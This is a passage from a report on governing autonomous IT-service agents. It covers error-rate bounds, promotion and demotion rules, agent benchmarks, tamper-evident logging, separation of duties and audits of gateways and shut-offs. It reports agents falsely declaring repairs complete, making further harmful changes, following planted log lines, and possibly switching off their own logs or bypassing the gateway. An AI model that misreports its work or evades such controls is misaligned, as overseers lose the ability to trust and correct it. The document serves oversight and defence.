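The formula requires the company to know whether each action was right, but an approval shows only that a person didn't object before the call ran. If reviewers catch a share d of the wrong actions and never refuse a correct one, the true bound is the calculated bound divided by d. After 40 approvals in a row, the bound is 12% if reviewers catch 60% of wrong actions, as assumed earlier for firewall changes, and 53% if they catch 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among its paid testers.

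The outcome of an action is better evidence, but it takes longer to appear. A trial of two to four weeks would count nearly all wrong access grants as successes. The company should therefore wait for the next access review, or ask a second person to judge a random sample of grants without seeing the first decision.

Trials are also rarely independent. If the company's 80 restarts came from 20 incidents of four restarts each, the restarts in each incident probably had the same cause and would tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 80 restarts count as only 32 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3.7% to 8.9%. If all 80 were restarts of a single program with a memory leak, the company would have tested little more than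 one case.

A quiet month may also contain none of the hard cases. Forty successful restarts under normal conditions do little to predict what the agent will do when 12 services fail together, and thousands of password resets for legitimate users don't test how the system handles an impostor. The company has to create such cases itself, for example by having its security team pose as employees.

### When the agent changes

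A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. In *ANI-Gamut*, one model had to reconfigure a network customer with 25 sites. It failed all six times using a command line, and succeeded all six times with a tool that accepted the whole request and checked the result. A supplier can therefore change an agent's reliability by redesigning a tool, even if the model stays the same.

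Changing the model can be just as unpredictable. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents look after simulated online services and compared the disruption to users with what happened when nobody intervened. With the model Kimi K2.5, one agent design caused 50% more disruption than no intervention, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it caused about 6% less. Another design did worse after the same switch, going from 13% less disruption to 1% more. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a company cannot assume that a new model will improve its agent.

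The company should record the versions of the model, the prompt, the tools and the policy rules with every trial. After a change, it can replay old cases to find obvious faults, then require approval again for the affected actions and start a new count. A new trial of 52 unlocks takes about three and a half hours of an approver's time, but a new trial of restarts outside an outage would last at least nine months. If the supplier replaced the model every quarter, these restarts would always need approval. It is therefore worth asking for a contract that lets the customer stay on one version of the model.

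### What to measure

Once the agent acts alone, approvers no longer produce any evidence. The company can get some from the gateway's log and the ticket system:

| Measure | Definition | Warning sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Share of actions that someone undoes within 30 days | A higher rate than technicians had | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| Repeat incidents | Share of repaired faults that return within seven days | A rise over a quarter | Faults that return with different symptoms |
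| Escalations | Share of cases that the agent hands to a person | A sudden rise or fall | Cases that it should have handed over |
| Denied calls | Share of proposed calls that the policy engine blocks | A sudden rise | Harmful calls that the rules allow |

Escalations may fall because the agent has become more capable, or because a new version has stopped recognising cases it cannot solve. The company can tell the two apart by checking reversals and repeat incidents, which should stay flat if the agent has improved.

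In *Your AI took action. Who's accountable?*, OpenText, another ITSM vendor, recommends dropping mean time to resolve as the main measure of success. An agent can close a ticket in seconds without solving the problem, so speed is a poor measure of its performance. OpenText would instead measure incidents prevented, the accuracy of the agent's decisions, and the share of incidents it handles alone within policy. Counting prevented incidents requires guessing what would otherwise have happened. The share handled alone rises whenever the company loosens its policy, even if the agent hasn't improved.

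### A promotion rule and a demotion rule

OpenText also has a promotion rule, under which people approve the agent's fixes until it has a documented success rate "approaching 100%". But the rule doesn't say how many cases that rate must be based on. An agent that succeeds in ten cases out of ten has a success rate of 100%, but its true error rate could still be 26%.

The invented company writes a fuller rule for production restarts outside an outage. The agent may restart a service alone if all of these conditions hold:

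- It has made 450 restarts with the current versions of the model, prompt and tools, without a serious error. Only one restart per incident counts.
- For each restart, the monitoring system confirmed that the service recovered and was still healthy a week later. An engineer also checked a random tenth of the cases.
- Reversals and repeat incidents were no more frequent than they were when technicians did the work.
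- The on-call team has rehearsed the shut-off procedure within the last 90 days.
- The service's owner agrees in writing. The promotion lapses after a year unless she renews it.

The number 450 comes from the cost formula, which gives a break-even error rate of 0.67% for these restarts. The company expects fewer than half of its services to qualify, because some owners will want to keep approving restarts themselves whatever the numbers are.

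The demotion rule has to work much faster:

| Event | New level | Condition for returning |
|---|---|---|
| One serious error, such as lost data or access for the wrong person | Advise | Engineers have found the cause, and the agent has passed a new trial |
| Eight or more reversals among a month's 600 installations | Act with approval | A month with no more than three |
| Repeat incidents double within a quarter | Act with approval | A quarter at the old rate |
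| New version of the model, prompt or tools | Act with approval | A new trial |

The threshold of eight is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If people normally reverse 0.5% of installations, the company expects three reversals a month, and eight or more would happen by chance in about 1.2% of months, or about once in seven years. If the rate rose to 2%, the company would expect 12 a month, and the rule would detect the change in the first month about 91% of the time. A threshold like this does not work for rare actions. At the same 0.5%, the 40 monthly firewall changes would produce one reversal every five months, so the company has to respond to a single serious error.

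A person should decide on each promotion, but the gateway can apply a demotion automatically. A demotion lasts until there is new evidence, whereas a circuit breaker holds the agent until someone finds the cause. A demotion that returns the 600 installations to approval adds 40 hours of staff work a month, and if nobody has those hours, managers will be tempted to suspend the rule. The company should decide in advance who would do the work.

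### How well agents repair systems

Published tests can help a company decide where to start, although most concern faults in cloud services and are little help with password resets. The results from 2025, including those for STRATUS on AIOpsLab, are now mainly of historical interest. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents with the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of scenarios in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services running. They did better in security compliance (25.2%) and managing cloud costs (25.8%).

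Those two tests were lenient about what counted as a repair. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) note in *Incident-Arena* that AIOpsLab accepted a repair if every service was running afterwards, and ITBench accepted one if the alert had cleared. The 2026 tests use newer models and, in most cases, stricter checks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests agents only on diagnosis, having them search saved records of an incident for the components that caused it. Leading models scored below 50% when the benchmark launched in May, according to the company's *ITBench-AA* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2% on the leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

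Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, gave agents 90 faults in running systems and scored diagnosis and repair separately. Tian and colleagues tested continuous operation, with about 60 faults in an hour and roughly six active at any time. Fu and colleagues used only 20 tasks but ran 3,000 trials, including the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best overall results were:

| Test | Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
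|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | Not tested |
| SREGym, Clark and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% |
| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Not scored | 64.3% |

The percentages are not comparable between tests. SRE-Marathon's repair figure is low partly because each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, so a correct repair after that gets no credit. The test also used cheaper models, but the highest repair rate of any method was only 2.4%, achieved by a fixed runbook with no language model. Load also appears to reduce performance. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from detection to repair when a run contained five faults, and none in the full test, though the short runs differed in other ways too. The possible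 effect of load is a reason to keep the cap of four restarts per incident even for an agent with a good record on single faults.

### Diagnosis and repair are different skills

In Clark and colleagues' test, agents repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had diagnosed wrongly, depending on the agent and the model. Some applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and others kept trying until something worked. Conversely, 11% to 32% of repairs failed after a correct diagnosis. A company that gives an agent more autonomy based on its repair record alone may be rewarding restarts that happened to work, and these stop working when the faults change. Claude Code managed both diagnosis and repair in 60.8% of the problems taken from older tests, but in only 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure, such as faulty disks.

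Fu and colleagues applied a stricter test to repairs. The service had to stay healthy under continued traffic for three minutes and, depending on the task, keep working after a restart or a recurrence of the fault's trigger. The agent also had to leave protected data intact and change only what the task permitted. In 1,638 trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 41% of these trials failed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent then made another change, such as raising a limit too far after setting it correctly.

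Agents that stopped making changes after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that made further changes. The company could therefore have the gateway block further changes to a service for a few minutes after a repair, while the monitoring system checks the result. Letting the model reason for longer helped little. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

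The ranking of the models is uncertain because the test has 20 tasks, 13 of them on one chat application. The test also has no human comparison, so it is hard to judge whether 64.3% is good. Fu and colleagues cite one test with such a comparison, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Published evidence on working systems is also thinnest where agents have the most authority, which Bilal and colleagues call the capability–assurance gap. Six of the eight systems that only read and diagnose have evidence from production, compared with one of the five that can prepare or make changes. The evidence for the other four comes from test environments. None of the 13 studies evaluated the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Bilal and colleagues did not have a second person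 repeat their classification of the studies, but with numbers this small, correcting a few errors would still leave the evidence thin.

This supports giving the invented company's agent autonomy over diagnosis well before repair. The agent can investigate every incident and draft a remedy alone, while engineers still approve most of the resulting changes.

### What "resolved" can hide

Vendors report much higher success rates than the independent tests do. ServiceNow claims to handle over 90% of its employees' requests, but that work is easier than repairing cloud services, so the two are hard to compare. Microsoft's figures for Azure SRE Agent are a closer comparison. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), a post on Microsoft's site, reports that for many internal teams the agent could investigate and mitigate roughly 50% of incidents on its own.

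According to the post, the best results came from incidents for which engineers had already written response plans and log queries, so that number partly reflects their preparation. After the team redesigned the agent's workspace, its score on new kinds of incidents rose from 45% to 75%. The score is based on whether the on-call engineer thought the investigation had addressed the real cause, so it measures diagnosis, not repair.

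sanchitmehta also describes how little of the work people could check. Engineers reviewed about fifty investigations a week while the agent handled ten thousand, and they chose the ones with low scores. That is a good way to find faults to fix, but it cannot give an error rate. If they had drawn the fifty at random and found no errors, the bound would be 5.8%, or up to 580 wrong investigations a week. Six such weeks would bring it down to 1%.

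An agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues found 595 trials in which the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and it declared the work complete in 549 of them. IBM and UC Berkeley examined 310 records of agents working on ITBench, using a list of failure types that includes giving up too soon and wrongly confirming success. A dashboard that counts closed tickets would show many such cases as resolved.

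Suppose a vendor reports that its agent resolved 900 of 1,000 tickets. Within a week, 60 of the employees each opened a new ticket about the same problem. Technicians had finished another 50 tickets, and the system had closed another 40 after employees stopped replying. The agent solved at most 750, or 75%, and that number may include access grants to the wrong people. A buyer should ask which tickets the vendor counted, who decided that they were resolved, and how many came back within 30 days.

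Gartner's 40% forecast for 2027, which IT-Online reports, combines demoting an agent with decommissioning it, though these are very different events. If the invented company requires approval for installations again after eight reversals, its demotion rule has worked as intended. A company that shuts down its agent after losing a database has discovered the problem too late. Anyone who tests the forecast later will need to count planned demotions separately.

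## Keeping records and auditing the controls

The promotion and demotion rules and any later investigation work only if the company knows what its agent did. Suppose an auditor asks in March why a supplier's server can reach the order system. The engineer who approved the firewall rule for Daniel Osei in October has left, and the agent now runs on a newer model, so the auditor has to reconstruct the change from the record alone.

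### What a record must hold

| Part of the record | Entry for the firewall change | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Daniel Osei, purchasing | Login system |
| Agent | Service desk agent, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools | Gateway |
| Evidence read | The ticket, the supplier's email and the existing firewall rules, as they stood that day | Gateway, which keeps copies |
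| Policy | Version 41 of the rules; result "ask" | Policy engine |
| Approver | The engineer's name, her refusal of 256 addresses and her approval of one | Approval system |
| Exact call | Allow 203.0.113.20 to reach the order system on port 443, and the account used | Gateway |
| Result | The firewall accepted the rule at 11:06 | Firewall |
| Reversal | None yet; otherwise who deleted the rule, when and why | Firewall and ticket system |

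The policy version matters because rules change. If the company shortened its age limit for CMDB entries from 90 days to 60 in January, an auditor who had only the current rules would report a December restart that relied on a 75-day-old entry as a breach. The restart complied with the rules in force at the time.

The company needs copies of the evidence because people overwrite CMDB entries and delete emails. A hash takes less space and reveals nothing confidential, but it can't be used to recover a deleted document. The company could keep full copies for actions that need approval and hashes for account unlocks. It should keep both for longer than it takes to discover errors, which is more than a year for access grants.

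Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the logs kept by Azure SRE Agent. They include every tool call with its arguments and output, the model used, each approval or refusal, and whether an incident ran in Review or Autonomous mode. Events from the same request share an identifier. The documented fields do not include the version of the policy rules or any later reversal, so customers have to record those elsewhere.

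### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

Microsoft describes this log as showing what the agent did, when and why. The "why" is much harder to establish. An agent can give a reason for any action, but that reason, like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, may not describe what led to the call. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends treating a model's outputs as assertions that need evidence. (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls.)

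Replaying the case gives better evidence of the cause. Take the earlier example of a planted log line that names the login server as the source of the fault. Suppose the agent proposes the restart in 17 of 20 runs with that line, but only once without it. The line is then the probable cause, whatever reason the agent gave. Engineers need many runs because a single run proves very little, as Stevens-Hall points out in *Agentic AI Governance*. They also need the old model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping as a clue if the record labels it as the agent's claim.

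### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log may delete evidence while following planted instructions, or while clearing out old files to resolve a ticket about a full disk. The gateway should therefore write to a separate store, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. Neither the agent nor the team that configures it should have any other access to that store.

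A hash chain makes later tampering visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate all the hashes, so every day the company should send the latest one to a system with different administrators. A hash chain cannot reveal actions that were never recorded in it, so the auditor has to look for those in the target systems' own logs.

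If the log store fails, the gateway should stop making changes until the store recovers. Azure customers should also test whether the agent can switch off or redirect its own log, because the agent's standard role lets it edit monitoring settings.

### Duties in financial-reporting audits

Companies listed in the United States must assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for the outside auditors who check those controls. Its standard *AS 2201* binds the auditors, not the IT department, and covers only controls that could affect the accounts. If the invented company were listed, its auditor would examine access to the finance system and changes to the order system, but would have little reason to look at the canteen menu site.

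Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both make an improper change and approve it. PCAOB's *AS 2110* tells auditors to understand how IT can undermine this separation, for example when IT staff have more access than their duties require. KPMG, an audit firm, reports that serious weaknesses in change management often arise because the people who develop a change can also put it into production. An agent that drafts a configuration and then applies it combines the same two roles.

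Under AS 2201, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a material error in the accounts, even if no such error has occurred. However, a control can count as effective despite occasional deviations.

Separation of duties also allows exceptions. COSO's general framework has managers separate incompatible duties, or choose alternative controls where that is impractical. AS 2201 makes a similar allowance for smaller companies with few accounting staff, and tells the auditor to check whether the alternatives work. In a two-person IT department, for example, the finance director could receive an alert for every change to the policy rules and review those changes each month.

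COSO's 2026 guidance, which is voluntary, is more specific about AI. It recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs. In one of its examples, an agent posts accounting entries by itself when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Changing that threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a sample of later entries. The invented company should apply the same procedure to any proposal to raise the limit of two restarts per incident.

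### European rules and the missing American checklist

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It is unrelated to Google's DORA research programme, discussed earlier. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters, and requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms must also have fall-back procedures for failed changes, and must document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them.

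Other articles of the same regulation require firms to log changes, protect those logs against tampering and deletion, and detect when logging fails. Firms must also be able to identify each person and system that accesses their information, so an agent should not share an account with technicians. For systems that support critical functions, they must check firewall rules at least every six months, which limits how long a mistaken rule can go unnoticed. The regulation does not bind the invented company, which is not a financial firm, but Article 17 is a useful standard for its design.

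The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and most IT agents are not high-risk. Resetting passwords and restarting an order system do not ordinarily fall within the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Two of those uses come close to IT work:

- Safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre.
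- Systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance.

An agent that scored technicians and assigned tickets accordingly could therefore qualify, even if it never changed a server. Its overseers would have to understand its limits, be aware of automation bias, and be able to override or stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The classification depends on intended use, so a company should recheck it whenever an agent is given a new kind of work.

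The American standards agency NIST does not yet offer a ready-made checklist for AI agents. It plans several "overlays", which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases in its update of 20 October 2026. NIST has published only one outline, in January 2026, and it covers predictive AI. The October update changed the project's name because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

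### Who is the independent approver?

Suppose the agent notices an outdated program on a laptop, opens a change ticket, assesses the update as a standard change and installs it. It has requested, assessed and carried out the change. A company could name several people or systems as the approver:

| Possible approver | Reason to accept it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop's user | A person is involved | She may have asked for nothing, and asking is not approving |
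| The change manager who approved this type of change | She decided in advance and does not run the agent | She did not see this case, and the agent may choose steps she did not foresee |
| The policy engine | It checks every call outside the model | It applies rules that people wrote and cannot answer for them |
| A second model | It examines each case before the call runs | It may make the same mistakes, and it cannot answer for them |
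| A person who approves each call | She judges the actual case | Her time is expensive, and her attention falls as requests rise |
| A person who reviews the change later | She can see the result | The change has already taken effect |

For routine changes, the change manager is the most convincing choice as approver. Her approval covers an individual change only as far as the policy rules limit the agent's choices. The rules for installing a program from the permitted list can fix the program, the version and the number of laptops, so she knows what she is approving. A general approval for firewall changes would leave the address, port and duration to the agent, so an engineer has to approve each change. In both cases, the policy engine enforces the approver's decision rather than making it, and its log shows whether the change stayed within that decision.

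This answer fails if the team that runs the agent can also edit the rules, because that team could then widen its own approval. It also fails if the agent decides the type of a change, because an agent that could label a firewall change "standard" would be choosing its own approver. The engine should therefore classify the change from the operation and target in the call, and ignore any label on the ticket.

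Some legal doubt remains about whether financial firms can approve types of change in advance. Article 17 lets them approve emergency changes afterwards but does not mention advance approval. Approval by an independent change manager seems consistent with the article's purpose, but a regulator could insist that somebody approve each change. A bank should settle this with its supervisor before relying on advance approval.

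### Dividing the duties between people

The invented company divides the work like this:

| Duty | Who has it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the agent's model, prompt and tools | Automation team | Edit the policy rules or the log |
| Write the policy rules | Security team | Configure the agent |
| Approve types of change and autonomy levels | Change manager and the system's owner | Configure the agent or edit the rules |
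| Approve individual calls | System owners and engineers | Approve their own requests |
| Administer the log | Staff outside IT operations | Change the agent, the rules or past entries |

Azure SRE Agent supports only part of this division. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an Author can write response plans but not approve actions, and auditors can have a Reader role. But whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, who can both approve actions and configure the agent. Standard Users can create scheduled tasks, which run in Autonomous mode by default. Going by the documentation, a Standard User could therefore schedule a change that she has no right to approve. A customer should test this and check who else has permission to create tasks.

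ITSM.tools' *Why AI Agent Governance Belongs in ITSM*, an article by an employee of the software vendor ManageEngine, recommends a named owner for every agent. This helps, but it does not settle who is accountable for a particular mistake. Suppose a trainee gains access to the directors' salaries. If the approval request described her correctly, the finance system's owner is accountable for accepting it. If the request showed the wrong department, the people who maintain the gateway or the staff directory have to explain the error. The audit record has to show which of these happened.

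### Tracing 25 actions

The company audits the agent once a year and after any major change. The automation team should not audit its own agent. Under AS 2201, outside auditors likewise should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

The auditor first traces 25 actions from one month. A purely random sample would have a 63% chance of containing no firewall change, so she samples every row of the autonomy table: five password resets, five access grants, three unlocks, three installations, one storage deletion, and two each of administrator account changes, outage restarts, other restarts and firewall changes. She selects about half from the gateway's log and the rest from the target systems' logs, where a call that bypassed the gateway would still appear.

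For Daniel Osei's firewall rule, the trace has six steps:

1. Confirm in the login system that he made the request.
2. Compare the agent's reason with the stored copy of the supplier's email.
3. Load version 41 of the rules, enter the recorded facts and check that the result is still "ask".
4. Check that the approver was a network engineer, that she had not made the request herself, and that her approval's hash matches the call.
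5. Find the same change in the firewall's own log.
6. Check whether the rule still exists and, if it doesn't, whether the record explains why.

Asking the engineer what happened would be quicker but would give much weaker evidence. AS 2201 ranks inquiry as the least persuasive test and does not accept it alone. It ranks re-performance, as in step 3, as the most persuasive. Re-performance suits the policy engine because the same rules and facts always produce the same result, but the auditor cannot test the model's decision this way.

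A clean sample of 25 actions is weak evidence that errors are rare. Even if the auditor had chosen all 25 at random, the upper bound on the error rate would be 11.3%, or about 250 actions a month. Such a sample would miss a fault that affected 2% of actions about 60% of the time. Two clean firewall changes are compatible with a failure rate of 78% for that type of change. The sample also cannot show that the engineer read the request carefully, or that next month's model will behave like this month's.

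Above all, a sample of calls cannot show that the controls would stop a harmful call, because it may not include any. AS 2201 does not let auditors infer from the absence of errors that a control works, so they have to test it directly.

### Attempting forbidden calls

The auditor next attempts forbidden calls in a test environment:

| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reset an administrator's password after a valid identity check | Deny |
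| Restart a listed service in an outage, with a CMDB entry confirmed 91 days ago | Ask |
| Send three restarts of one service at the same moment | Allow two, ask about the third |
| Use the approval for port 443 to open port 3389 | Refuse |
| Install a permitted program while the log store is offline | Refuse |
| Delete a log entry with the agent's account | Refuse |

She sends these calls straight to the gateway or the log store with the agent's test credentials. If she asked the agent to make them, the model might refuse, which would hide a missing rule. She also has to confirm that the test environment has the same rules and permissions as production, because otherwise the results don't apply to production.

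She should vary the calls from year to year so that nobody can prepare for them. She may be able to reuse some earlier results for the policy engine, because AS 2201 lets auditors rely on past tests of an automated control if they verify that it has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes still work. But such a control may also depend on its data. An unchanged rule about CMDB entries can produce wrong results if people have begun to confirm entries without checking them.

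### Looking for ways around the gateway

To find bypasses, the auditor lists every account and token the agent can reach, including any left on its machine. She then tries to connect directly to each target system from that machine. According to Microsoft, AWS permission rules can distinguish direct calls from requests that come through AWS's own tool server for agents. A company that uses that server can therefore block its agent's direct calls and test whether the block works.

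She then compares the logs. Suppose the staff directory shows 1,187 unlocks and resets by the agent's accounts in a month, but the gateway recorded only 1,180. Even if the other seven were legitimate requests, the gap is serious, because anyone who stole the agent's credentials might use the same route without a policy check.

A search for the agent's accounts can miss actions the agent took on behalf of a user, because the target system may record only the user's name. Microsoft's directory logs can help find these actions, since they can identify an agent as the initiator or performer of an operation. The auditor should make one change of this kind herself and check how each system records it.

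### Checking the settings and the shut-off

A program can compare every configured autonomy level with the approved one, so the auditor does not need to take a sample. She exports the level for each tool, trigger and scheduled task, and the list of people in each role, and compares them with the signed autonomy table. She also looks for promotions that have lapsed and for changes to the model or prompt without a change ticket. The ITSM.tools article claims that most changes to agents after deployment happen without review, testing or documentation. It gives no figures, but a company can easily count how many of its own changes skipped these steps.

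Finally, the auditor watches the on-call engineer rehearse the shut-off. The head of IT knows the date, but the engineer does not. Beforehand, the agent queues a harmless test program for installation on 20 spare laptops. The auditor times the shut-off from the target systems' logs, because the gateway's log might end when the gateway starts refusing calls. If any of the laptops install the program after the engineer reports that the agent is off, the shut-off procedure has missed the queue in the laptop management system.
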